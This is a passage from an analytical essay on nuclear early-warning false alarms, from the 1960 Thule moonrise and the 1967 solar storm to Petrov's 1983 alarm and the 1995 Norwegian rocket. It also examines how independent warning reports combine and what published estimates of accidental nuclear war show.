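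The best argument against Podvig's view is the fear of a blinding explosion. Losing the radars to a single missile would have mattered a great deal, and Russia had no satellites that could reliably warn of the submarine missiles that might follow. But a state that waits for explosions on its own territory before it retaliates can do without its radars for a while, provided that its command posts survive. Someone who believes that Russia would have fired on warning should find the episode much more frightening than Podvig does, and most of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it would have.

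Postol drew a different lesson, which holds whatever Yeltsin did. Officers had reacted sharply to one rocket when nobody expected a war, and he asked what they would do "in a high state of tension". Relations were unusually good in January 1995. In 1994 Russia had agreed with the United States and Britain to stop aiming missiles at each other, and had exchanged a similar pledge with China.

Podvig wrote in 2005 that the danger of this incident had been seriously exaggerated, but that keeping missiles ready to fire on warning does create a risk of an accidental launch. In a crisis, some of the safeguards that existed in 1995 might already be gone. According to the 2001 chapter, once the forces are on high alert, the president can issue the preliminary command without any signal from the early-warning system. If a research rocket were launched after that command, it would appear on officers'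 screens when their missiles were already connected.

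## Moonrise, a solar storm and sunlight on clouds

Natural events set off three other well-known alarms. In 1960 an American radar picked up the rising Moon. In 1967 a burst of radio noise from the Sun swamped several American radars at once, and in 1983 Soviet satellites detected sunlight reflected from clouds. No government could have sent a launch notice for these events or answered a telephone call asking what they were, so the officers on duty had to identify them from their instruments and from what they knew of the world outside.

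### The Moon over Thule, October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of three radar sites the United States built to detect missiles coming over the North Pole. The first site, at Thule in north-west Greenland, began limited operations on 1 October 1960, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history. Four antennas there, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, sent out radio pulses in two flat fans, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would project its path and point of impact.

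On 5 October the Moon rose through the lower fan, and the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, then the highest. Stone and Banner (2000) date the alarm to 6 September in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*. October is more likely, because Thule was not yet operating in early September and Ray gives the later date, as do Wainstein and colleagues.

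A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and its clock restarts with every pulse. The Thule radars sent 27 pulses a second, according to ArmsNet, an online database of weapons. Radio waves travel at 299,792 km/s, so between one pulse and the next they can go out and back over a distance of

299,792 / (2 × 27) ≈ 5,550 km.

That was ample for missiles, which the radars were meant to detect out to about 4,800 km. An echo from further away arrives after the next pulse has gone out, and the clock then times it from the wrong pulse. Radar engineers call this an ambiguous return or second-sweep echo, as the training text *Ambiguous Returns* explains. The Moon is about 384,400 km away, so its echo took 2.6 seconds to come back, and by then the radar had sent 69 more pulses. Timed from the last of these, the Moon would have appeared at a distance of

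384,400 − (69 × 5,552) ≈ 1,300 km.

The exact figure is not very significant. The Moon's distance varies by some 50,000 km over a month, so the false range could have been anything from zero to 5,550 km, and a missile might appear at any of those distances.

The Moon's echo was strong enough to notice because the Moon is so large. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, and the Moon was 80 times further away than the most distant missile the radars were built to find, so distance alone made its echo about 40 million times fainter. But engineers had designed this kind of radar to detect an object of one square metre, and the face of the Moon covers nearly ten trillion square metres. Even if the surface reflected only a few per cent of the signal, its echo was thousands of times stronger than a distant warhead's.

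Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes this as a problem that nobody had considered during the design. In 1957 the Air Force required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the Moon. The oversight is odd because much of the Thule equipment was modeled on an experimental radar at Millstone Hill, Massachusetts, which Stone and Banner credit with pioneering work on detecting the Moon. Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which would have followed individual objects and reduced false alarms. The Air Force had postponed it to save money, and construction did not finish until July 1961.

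### What the officers asked

The two official histories agree that the alarm was recognizably false because the computer predicted no points of impact. Ray adds that the Moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one. At a range of 3,000 km the fans are only about 180 km apart, and a climbing missile would cover that in a minute or two. Even 20 minutes seems short for the Moon, which climbs no more than about 3.5 degrees an hour that far north. NORAD and Strategic Air Command both treated the warning as false.

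Before NORAD could alert the president or the bombers, somebody had to telephone the radar site to confirm the warning. Stone and Banner write that an Air Force captain at Thule asked for time because he thought the radar was malfunctioning. He switched off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms, the echoes stopped, and he correctly inferred that they came from the Moon. He could not have known that from the test alone, since echoes from real missiles would have stopped too. The test showed that the signals were reflections of the radar's own pulses rather than interference or an electrical fault. To recognise the Moon, he would have had to notice the echoes continuing for two and a half seconds after the transmitter went off, or look outside.

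Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits Brainerd Holmes, an engineer with the contractor, with diagnosing the problem when someone phoned him at home in New Jersey. Both stories could be true, since staff at the site and the contractor would each have been looking for the cause.

The most quoted question of the night is "Where is Khrushchev?", which Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge of NORAD that day, is supposed to have asked. An officer told him that the Soviet leader was in New York. The story was in print by 1961, when an article in Amerikai Magyar Szó, a newspaper for Hungarian Americans, argued that an attack would have seemed more believable if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter. Neither official history mentions the question. If Slemon did ask it, it was a good question, because a Soviet attack was much less likely with Khrushchev in an American city and no sensor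 could have shown where he was.

Later accounts differ on how many missiles the system reported. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, an early press clipping in the CIA's files, mentions one. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens, and a television re-creation reviewed in Time's *Actuals* showed more than a hundred, with officers considering advising Washington to retaliate. Wright puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 per cent, but also notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others "a sense of panic". The official histories don't give a missile count or a percentage, and they don't mention panic. The official historians may have been lenient towards the Air Force, but Ray records the maximum alarm level, which he could have left out if he had wanted to hide the embarrassment.

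The contractor first proposed a test that removed most but not all of the false alarms from the Moon. Then a member of a visiting team from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought of changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. An echo from the Moon takes longer than that, so it would always arrive after the receiver had switched frequency. The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961. According to Stone and Banner, the change ended these false alarms.

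### Radio noise from the Sun, May 1967

By 1967 the system also had sites in Alaska and northern England. On 23 May, all three sites appeared to be deliberately jammed. In 2016, Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues used scientific records and the memories of people involved to reconstruct what happened, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*.

A large, unstable group of sunspots produced three flares that day, along with one of the strongest radio bursts anyone had ever measured. An observatory in Massachusetts recorded 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz. The warning radars worked at 440 MHz, where nobody was measuring the Sun. But the burst stretched from 10 to 9,000 MHz, and Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the radars received extremely strong noise.

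A radar must detect very faint echoes, so any other source on the same frequency can interfere. One solar flux unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz, so the burst delivered nearly 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. By a rough calculation from ArmsNet's figures for the Thule radar, the echo of a one-square-metre warhead at 3,000 km would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the same units. An antenna pointing straight at the Sun would therefore have received noise about 200 times stronger than the echo. Antennas pointing elsewhere would have received less, but they also pick up some radiation from the sides and back, and the Sun was above the horizon at all three sites.

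Unlike the Moon, the burst could cause alarm without looking like a missile, because military commanders regarded full-scale jamming of their warning radars as a potential act of war. An attacker would want to blind the radars before launching. Wainstein and colleagues explain that an enemy could black out or deceive the system, but that doing so might reveal the attack. Treating jamming as a warning was a sensible way to protect a vulnerable radar, but it meant that losing the radar for an innocent reason also counted as evidence of an attack. Losing three sites thousands of miles apart at once would have looked even worse, though it was also a clue that the source was very far away.

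The timing was bad. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade to the system as fully operational only eight days earlier, so the operators had little experience with the new equipment. The crisis that led to the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 was also building.

### The forecasters in the mountain

The Air Force had people who could recognise the cause. Its weather service had begun forecasting solar activity in the early 1960s, partly because the Sun and the aurora interfered with NORAD's radars. In autumn 1965 the forecast centre had one forecaster and one observer. By May 1967 it was working around the clock inside Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado, and issuing four forecasts a day. Observers in the United States, Greece and the Philippines sent it reports.

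The forecasters could not have predicted the minute of the burst, because radio waves from a flare travel at the speed of light and reach the Earth just as the flare becomes visible. But they knew that the sunspot group was dangerous, since it had produced another great burst two days before, and they could match the radar trouble with observations from the observatories. Colonel C. K. Anderson and his staff, in particular Major Donald Sherry and Captain Lee Snyder, persuaded senior officers at NORAD that the Sun was probably the cause, and Strategic Air Command kept its bombers on the ground.

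Knipp and colleagues argue that the forecasters turned "a grave situation into a manageable one". The evidence for the solar storm is excellent, but the evidence for the military side is much weaker, and some of it comes from online tributes written after Anderson's death in 2015. An Air Force document from the early 1980s, quoted in a later presentation, supports the outline of the military account. It records that the weather service told NORAD about the storm in real time, but that other agencies did not know and made "uninformed decisions", which it does not describe.

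Several of the co-authors are also retired members of the weather service and are describing a major success by their own organisation. They may be right, but nobody has published a log from NORAD or a bomber base that shows how long the uncertainty lasted or how far preparations went. Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* reports Knipp's view that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, and adds that no detailed accounts from the bases exist.

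Knipp and colleagues worry most about what would have happened if the bombers had taken off. Strategic Air Command spoke to its aircraft mainly by high-frequency radio, which the storm had badly disrupted. They write that crews were trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled, which is hard to reconcile with other descriptions of the bomber force. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the great advantage of bombers was that commanders could launch them on a doubtful warning without committing them to strike. The press clipping in the CIA's files describes a separate "go" signal at least two hours after an alarm. If the crews needed a further order to attack, a radio blackout should have kept that order from reaching them. A mass take-off would still have been dangerous, because Soviet officers might have detected it and taken it for an attack.

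Radar operators had made the same mistake in the Second World War, when they reported radio noise from the Sun as enemy jamming. Specialists had known about the effect for over twenty years, but the officers deciding whether the United States was under attack needed someone on site who remembered it.

### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer south-west of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. The reports came from Oko, the Soviet network of infrared warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the control centre.

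The satellites watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising rocket would show up against black space instead of bright ground. This angle normally kept reflected sunlight out of the picture. But it was early afternoon over the missile fields, and the Sun, the satellite and some high clouds had lined up so that sunlight bounced off the clouds into the sensor. The computer classified the bright spots as launches.

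Relations between the two countries were about as bad as they had been at any time since 1962. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter pilot had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet controllers had apparently mistaken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft. Soviet intelligence had also spent two years looking for signs that the United States was planning a surprise attack.

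Chatham House has collected Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning, mostly from interviews that he gave years later:

- An American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and they would not all come from one base.
- The system gave its report the highest grade of reliability, which Petrov believed it could not technically do under the conditions that night.
- Engineers had rushed the satellites into service and a dozen had already failed. Petrov had himself spent several weeks debugging the main computer.
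- Neither the ground radars nor the visual observers had confirmed a launch.
- He had a strong feeling that the United States would not attack like this.

The number of missiles was the best of these reasons, because it would have held even if the satellites had been working perfectly. The lack of radar confirmation was a weaker reason, because radar can't confirm a satellite warning until the missiles rise above its horizon, which would have taken many minutes for missiles from the United States. When Petrov first had to decide, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not there had been an attack. The lack of radar contact became strong evidence only later, when the missiles should have come into view and hadn't. Seeing nothing through the telescopes was also weak evidence, because the weather was poor.

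In Chatham House's account, Petrov checked the readings of other satellites and found that they matched the first. This is puzzling because a reflection depends on the exact angle between the Sun, the cloud and the observer, so a second satellite in a different position should not have detected it. Either the matching readings came from the same satellite's data, or part of the story was garbled in retelling.

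Petrov later said that he had put the odds at "50/50", but he reported a false alarm to his superiors without conveying that doubt, and then had to wait to find out whether he was right. The officers whom the designer of the Cheget described in 1995 did the opposite, passing an ambiguous report upwards to avoid blame for stopping it. Petrov was right, which was lucky, but no one would design a safeguard that relied on a duty officer reporting an even chance of attack as no chance.

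### Had the warning already gone higher?

Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that if the satellite alert had gone up the chain, retaliation "would have been almost certain", but they cite nothing for this. They also say both that Petrov did not report and that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction.

Petrov certainly did report, but it is unclear whether the system had already done so automatically. Eric Schlosser, an American journalist, writes that the system had alerted the General Staff and that Petrov's job was to advise them whether the attack was real. Three specialists on warning systems, Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol, thought the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically. Chatham House leaves the question open but says the general understanding is that senior officials did not discuss the attack at the time.

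If the warning went no further than Petrov, a different officer might have passed it on. If the General Staff already had it, Petrov was only advising them, and several other people also had a chance to notice that an attack with five missiles made no sense. His judgement would still have mattered, because the generals needed someone who understood the satellites, but much less would have depended on who was on shift. Petrov was filling in for a sick colleague. Soviet records could settle which account is right, but none has appeared. The outside world did not hear of the alarm until the 1990s, when General Yury Votintsev mentioned it in his memoirs. Petrov thought the army had kept quiet because, as he said in 2004, it could not have decorated him without blaming somebody, above all the famous scientists who had designed the system.

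### Removing the cause

A natural event is easier to deal with than a person's behaviour because it does not adapt to countermeasures. Once engineers understand how a natural signal, such as a radar echo from the Moon, enters a warning system, they can keep it out, and the remedy continues to work. In 1984 the Soviet Union added a warning satellite in geostationary orbit that viewed the missile fields from another angle, so a reflection that caused a false alarm on one satellite was unlikely to cause one on the other.

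Ray describes several more repairs of this kind at the early American sites. After the problem with the Moon, vehicles driving near the antennas and test equipment that gave off radio signals caused false reports. The staff fitted the vehicles with suppressors and moved the equipment into screened rooms. Then satellites and their debris set off alarms until engineers modified the system in July 1961. Each repair worked, but the engineers made it only after an alarm had revealed the fault, so Ray's list is less reassuring about future faults than about those already fixed.

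No filter can easily recover an echo from beneath much stronger noise on the same frequency, so after 1967 the Air Force relied on warning people about solar activity. On 15 July 2002 it reported a solar flare, and a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that the radar had shown several incoming objects that did not exist. The interference was of the same kind as in 1967, but the false targets were more misleading than the earlier noise. This time, forecasters had sent out a warning about the flare.

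### The meteor of June 2002

Five weeks before that flare, on 6 June 2002, a small asteroid blew up in the atmosphere over the Mediterranean between Greece and Libya. American satellites recorded a flash with about the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion did no known harm, and few people noticed it.

India and Pakistan were then close to war. Gunmen had attacked the Indian parliament the previous December, and the two countries had moved hundreds of thousands of troops to their border. General Simon Worden of US Space Command said later that year that the asteroid would have exploded over South Asia if it had arrived a few hours earlier. He was right, because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour and Islamabad is about 52 degrees east of the explosion, at almost the same latitude. Worden argued that neither country had the sensors to tell such a blast from a nuclear one, and that the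 panic might have started a nuclear war.

Worden's scenario is hypothetical, unlike the three alarms. Nobody in India or Pakistan mistook the meteor for an attack, and no warning system raised an alarm. Worden was also arguing for more spending on asteroid detection, and a near miss with nuclear war was a useful illustration.

He did identify a danger absent from the other cases. A state that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating won't retaliate over a moonrise or a reflection, but a meteor can be mistaken for the explosion itself. India and Pakistan had rudimentary warning systems, so their first evidence of a real attack might also have been a flash in the sky and a report from a frightened local commander.

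But the meteor would not have resembled a nuclear attack for long. Meteors leave no radioactivity, and one that breaks up tens of kilometres above the ground does not flatten a city. Within an hour or so, both governments would have found their bases and capitals intact. In February 2013 a meteor with roughly twenty times the energy exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia and broke thousands of windows, and no Russian nuclear alarm has come to light. This only partly tests Worden's argument, because Russia was at peace that morning and had far better sensors than India or Pakistan had in 2002. He was concerned with what two armies that already expected the worst might do in the first few minutes.

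## Why none of these events led to a launch

Between 1956 and 1995, six events gave American, Soviet or Russian officers some reason to wonder whether an attack had begun, but none led to a launch.

| Event | Cause | Detected by | Tension | Time available | Highest level reached | What settled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | A rumour about MiGs, a lost British bomber and two unconfirmed sightings | Observers and intelligence staff | High | Hours | Eisenhower, through Eden's later report | No attack followed | Weak, except on the bomber |
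| Thule, 1960 | The rising Moon | One American radar site | Moderate | About 15 minutes | The officer in charge of NORAD | No predicted impacts, and a check at the site | Good on the alarm, weak on who said what |
| U-2, 1962 | A lost American aircraft | Soviet air-defence radars | Extreme | Hours | Khrushchev, by the next day | The plane left and Kennedy explained | Strong on the flight, weak on the Soviet reaction |
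| Solar storm, 1967 | Radio noise from the Sun | Three American radar sites | Moderate but rising | Unknown, as no missiles appeared | Senior officers at NORAD | Solar forecasters | Strong on the storm, weak on the reaction |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Soviet satellites | High | 8 to 15 minutes | Warning headquarters, perhaps the General Staff | Petrov's judgement, then empty radar screens | Mostly Petrov's own interviews |
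| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A research flight | Russian radars | Low | About 20 minutes, or 3 if it carried a bomb to blind the radars | A command centre in Moscow, perhaps Yeltsin | Longer tracking | Strong on the flight, disputed on the briefcase |

None of these events combined a crisis, only minutes to respond and a warning that certainly reached a head of government. The alarms of 1956 and 1962 came during crises, but they concerned aircraft, so commanders had hours. In 1995 the Russians had minutes, but nobody expected a war. Petrov had very little time and tensions were high, but his alarm may have gone no further than his superiors. The false report of a missile heading for Tampa in October 1962 also came during a crisis and left only minutes to respond, but it concerned a single missile. There is therefore least evidence about the most important case, in which a head of government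 receives a warning during a crisis and has minutes to decide.

### Reasons for doubt

Officers judged each report against what they already believed about the other side. If the story about Air Marshal Slemon is true, he asked where Khrushchev was before he asked about the radar. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes the same point about the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so staff were sceptical from the start. They might have doubted the same display less a few months later, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

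The American warning system went further and made political judgement part of its rules. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's description of how NORAD reached a high-confidence assessment. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general estimate of whether the Soviet Union was likely to attack. "Positive indications from any two of these sources were sufficient," Blair wrote. In a crisis, when a false alarm was most dangerous, intelligence could already supply one of the two, so a single false alarm from a satellite or a radar would be enough for a high-confidence assessment without confirmation from a second sensor.

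In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack, so solar noise like that of 1967 could have supplied the second sign.

A second source of information settled only some of these alarms. In 1967 observatories reported the solar flare, and in 1983 the missiles did not appear on radar. At Thule and in northern Russia, staff relied on further data from the radar that had raised the alarm. The 1962 alarm ended when the plane left. Two kinds of sensor did not falsely agree on an attack in any of the six cases, so these cases don't show what officers would do if that happened.

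Warning systems could agree on a false alarm by coincidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the alarm of November 1979 would have been much more serious if radars had picked up unrelated missile launches at the same time. The National Security Archive reports that Sagan raises the same possibility. It is plausible, because Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise four months after the alarm.

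The small size of the supposed attack was a reason for doubt in 1962, 1983 and 1995, when the sensors showed one aircraft, five missiles and one rocket respectively. Size gave no reason for doubt in 1967, when there was nothing to count, or during the Suez crisis, when the rumour was of a hundred fighters. Small size also doesn't rule out a real attack, since a single missile could be the opening shot, meant to blind the radars.

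### How much four reports are worth

The Suez story, with its four alarming reports in one night, raises the question of how much several weak reports add up to. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them. One starts with the odds of an attack before any report arrived, then multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each report:

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × ratio 4

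If four independent reports are each ten times more likely during an attack than without one, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 10,000. In a calm period, the odds that an attack is beginning might be 1 to 100,000, and the four reports would raise them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. In a crisis, the odds might start at 1 to 1,000, and the same reports would raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent.

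| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of attack in a calm period | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 10 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Four reports with one shared cause | 30 | 0.03% | 3% |
| Four reports, two of them from the same rumour | 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| Four independent reports | 10,000 | 9% | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but the table shows how much the estimated probability of an attack depends on whether the reports are independent. An officer who treated four linked reports as independent would think an attack nearly certain when its real probability was 3 per cent.

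The figure of 30 may look suspiciously low for four reports worth 10 each, but one rumour is enough to produce it. Suppose that an attack would certainly bring all four reports. Suppose also that, without an attack, there is a 1 in 20 chance of a rumour that makes each report 90 per cent likely, and that other mistakes bring each report's overall chance up to 1 in 10. Each report on its own is then still worth 10. But the chance of getting all four without an attack is about

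1/20 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1/30,

because once the rumour is going round, all four reports are likely to follow. (Getting all four through separate mistakes would be so rare that it hardly changes the total.)

At Suez, the report of a hundred MiGs and the alarm over the lost Canberra came from the same rumour. Counting them as one report is enough to lower the crisis figure in the table from 91 to 50 per cent.

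The starting odds are harder to estimate than the ratios. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, notes that American participants in the Cuban missile crisis gave widely varying estimates of the risk of war. Even if they had agreed, the risk for the whole crisis would be the wrong starting point for judging a single warning. If the crisis had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in war over 13 days, the chance of an attack beginning in any particular hour was about 1 in 3,000. A duty officer who starts from 1 in 10 when a warning arrives will be far too ready to believe it.

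The same arithmetic explains why a report of a small attack is hard to believe. Suppose the Soviet satellites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting five missiles on a given night, and only 1 in 1,000 American attacks would have opened with five missiles. Petrov's report would then have been equally likely with or without an attack, so it would have been no evidence of one, however reliable the system normally was. A report of a thousand missiles would have been much stronger evidence, unless the fault was one that produced false reports of many missiles, as the simulated attack did in 1979.

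### How an alert links reports together

Staffs on alert are especially likely to produce reports that aren't independent of each other. People in different places have heard the same warning and are looking for the same thing, so they interpret unclear signals the same way. Borning (1987) argued in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error in a time of great tension. If a radar operator and an intelligence analyst both relax their standards because of the same telegram, their reports will agree partly because of the telegram.

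An alert can also create new events to misread and take away the people who would check them, as happened with the radars the Air Force turned towards Cuba in 1962.

A false alarm is most dangerous when the other side reacts to the response it triggers. On 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip made it seem that Soviet missiles were on their way, the crews of about 100 B-52 bombers started their engines and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii. Soviet observers could have noticed some of this. If Soviet commanders had raised their own readiness in response, American sensors would have picked up real Soviet preparations, which would have seemed to confirm the false warning. Requiring confirmation from two sensors would not prevent this, because both would be working properly and detecting real activity.

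Borning treated the two countries' nuclear forces as a single interacting system. He thought it had enough human checks to absorb one or two errors in calm times, but he was less confident about a crisis. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980. When reporters asked Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defence, about the danger of each side's alert setting off the other's, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

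Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive. He could have read about it in American newspapers, which had reported it a few days before. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert while it was happening, which matters because a newspaper report after the event can't start a chain of alerts.

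### What an unbroken record can prove

It is tempting to conclude from six harmless outcomes that the danger was small. Statistically, six is very few. If each event had the same probability p of leading to a launch, and the events were independent, the chance of getting through all six would be (1 − p)⁶. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

Even if each of the six events had a 39 per cent chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been a one in twenty chance of no launch at all. At 10 per cent each, the chance of no launch would have been more than half. It is therefore impossible to tell from the outcomes alone whether the risk per event was one in ten or one in a million.

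Nobody who knows the cases would put the chance of a launch at 39 per cent. In 1956 Eisenhower refused to move the tankers, and there is no account of anyone in 1995 issuing the preliminary command that a Russian launch requires. Details of how far each alarm went are much better evidence than the fact that no launch followed, but they are missing for the Soviet side in 1962 and 1983.

Counting more events might give a better figure, and there were many American warning conferences. Barrett and colleagues list the number of missile display conferences on possible threats for each of the seven years from 1977 to 1983: 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255. They don't say which figure belongs to which year, but Hart and Goldwater reported 78 for 1979, and the 69 conferences in the first half of 1980 are consistent with a total of 149 for that year. The list is therefore probably in date order,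 which would mean the number rose almost sixfold.

*Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) says the Pentagon starts a conference when sensors detect a missile launch. More Soviet tests or more sensitive sensors could therefore have increased the number of conferences even if the danger had not risen.

The seven figures add up to 999. Over the same period there were six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years and none in the other four. In *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, Marsh (1985) also counts six false alarms, in 1978, 1979 and 1980. So about one possible threat in 170 reached the second level, and none reached the third, which would have brought in the president. NORAD stopped releasing the numbers in the mid-1980s, and no comparable Soviet or Russian figures are public.

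Almost any estimate of the probability of launch is possible, depending on which events are counted. The table gives two figures for each choice. The first is the highest probability of launch per event that is compatible with no launches, at 95 per cent confidence. The second is an average estimate from a formula that Barrett and colleagues use. The formula assumes that every probability is equally plausible at the start, and gives 1/(n + 2) after n events without a launch.

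| Events counted as chances for a launch | Number | Highest compatible probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in which a leader reportedly considered launching (1995, disputed) | 1 | 95% | 33% |
| The six events compared above, or the six threat assessment conferences | 6 | 39% | 13% |
| A wider collection of nuclear incidents | 60 | 5% | 2% |
| Conferences on possible threats, 1977 to 1983 | 999 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

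*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) has the wider collection, with 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They include crises and accidents of many kinds, so the probability of a launch almost certainly differed between them. Duty officers dismissed nearly all of the threats in the last row before anyone senior had heard of them. That row is the most reassuring because it shows that the staff could filter routine signals, but it is also the least relevant because it doesn't show what a president would do with one that got through.

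Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for being frightening. The political scientist Andrew Bennett writes that case studies cannot give precise estimates of past nuclear risks, and that there were presumably more close calls than public sources reveal. The sample is also skewed toward alarms that ended safely, since there might be few people left to study one that led to a full nuclear exchange.

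After the false alarms of June 1980, US defence secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that another might come, but said that because people checked the data there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had written in November 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Brown may have been right about the alarms he had seen, but a handful of successes is too few to show that human checks would always prevent a mistaken launch.

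### Published estimates of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. They multiplied how often serious false alarms occur by the chance that one reaches the national leaders and the chance that the leaders would then decide to launch. They did this separately for calm periods and crises. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values from those ranges.

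| Assumption | Average | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time | 2% a year | 0.9% a year | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would do so only in a crisis | 1% a year | 0.3% a year | 0.001% to 5% |

The range is more informative than the average. In the first row, its upper end is 350 times its lower end. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to weigh the ranges and trends more heavily than any single value.

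About half of the average risk in the first row comes from crises, even though the model averages only about fourteen hours of crisis a year. The annual chance of a crisis is most likely 2 per cent and at most 6 per cent, and each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

Crises are so dangerous in the model mainly because it accepts weaker evidence in them. A false alarm from one sensor can go to the leaders if the staff have not resolved it in time. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolving an alarm usually takes about three and a half minutes, but sometimes much longer. From their equation, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

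e^(−decision time / average time to resolve it).

Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) puts the most likely American decision time in a crisis at about 20 minutes for a land-based missile and just over 3 minutes for a submarine-launched one. Under the equation, the chance that an alarm would still be unresolved by then is about 0.3 per cent for the land-based missile and 40 per cent for the submarine-launched one. For a submarine missile fired at Russia, the most likely decision time is effectively zero, so almost no alarm could be resolved in time. In the model, keeping submarines far from the other country's coast therefore has a large benefit. If both countries did so credibly, the median risk in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

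The model has the least evidence for its estimate of how likely a leader is to launch. For a crisis, it treats every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, because no known case applies. For calm periods, it uses a single case, the Norwegian rocket, which Barrett and colleagues describe as the only alarm known to have led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. The leader did not launch, and from that one case the model derives an average launch probability of one in three.

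But Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin. If he is right, the case does not belong in the calculation, and the formula goes back to one in two. This part of the model would then become more pessimistic because the incident was less frightening, since it would lose its only example of a leader holding back. That is a good reason not to take either fraction seriously.

The result for crises also looks high. If the average risk from crises is 1 per cent and the average annual chance of a crisis is about 2.7 per cent, more than a third of crises would end in a mistaken launch. The model's main example of such a crisis, Cuba in 1962, did not end in one. One example can't refute the estimate, especially as the model describes warning systems that date from about 1975, but a range from 0 to 100 per cent is too weak a basis for an estimate this high.

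Other choices in the model push the result up or down. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, including the chance of a crisis, which they base mostly on the Cold War. But the model leaves out many ways a warning system could fail. It also uses American conference counts that were thirty years old in 2013 and applies them to Russia as well.

As a check, they found that 37 years without an accidental war, from 1975 to 2012, is compatible with a risk of up to 8 per cent a year. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the limit to just under 6 per cent, which excludes the top of the range in the first row but not the averages. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would still have been about one in three.

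Hellman had earlier estimated the risk of nuclear war between the two countries at about 1 per cent a year. That is close to the median in the first row, although his figure also covers deliberate war. The agreement is weak support, because Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis from Hellman's work. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* lists two figures for Hellman, 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which differ by a factor of five.

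### Two airliners

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm, so the estimates depend on guesses about what people will do. But alerted forces have fired conventional missiles at harmless aircraft, as Soviet air defences did on 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm.

Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Alaska when an error in using the autopilot took it towards the Kamchatka Peninsula. According to Chatham House, Soviet controllers mistook it for an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft that was in the area that night, waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. Both aircraft had four engines under the wings. When their paths crossed on the radar, the operators lost the RC-135 and began following Flight 007, a Boeing 747, applying to it what they had correctly learned about the RC-135.

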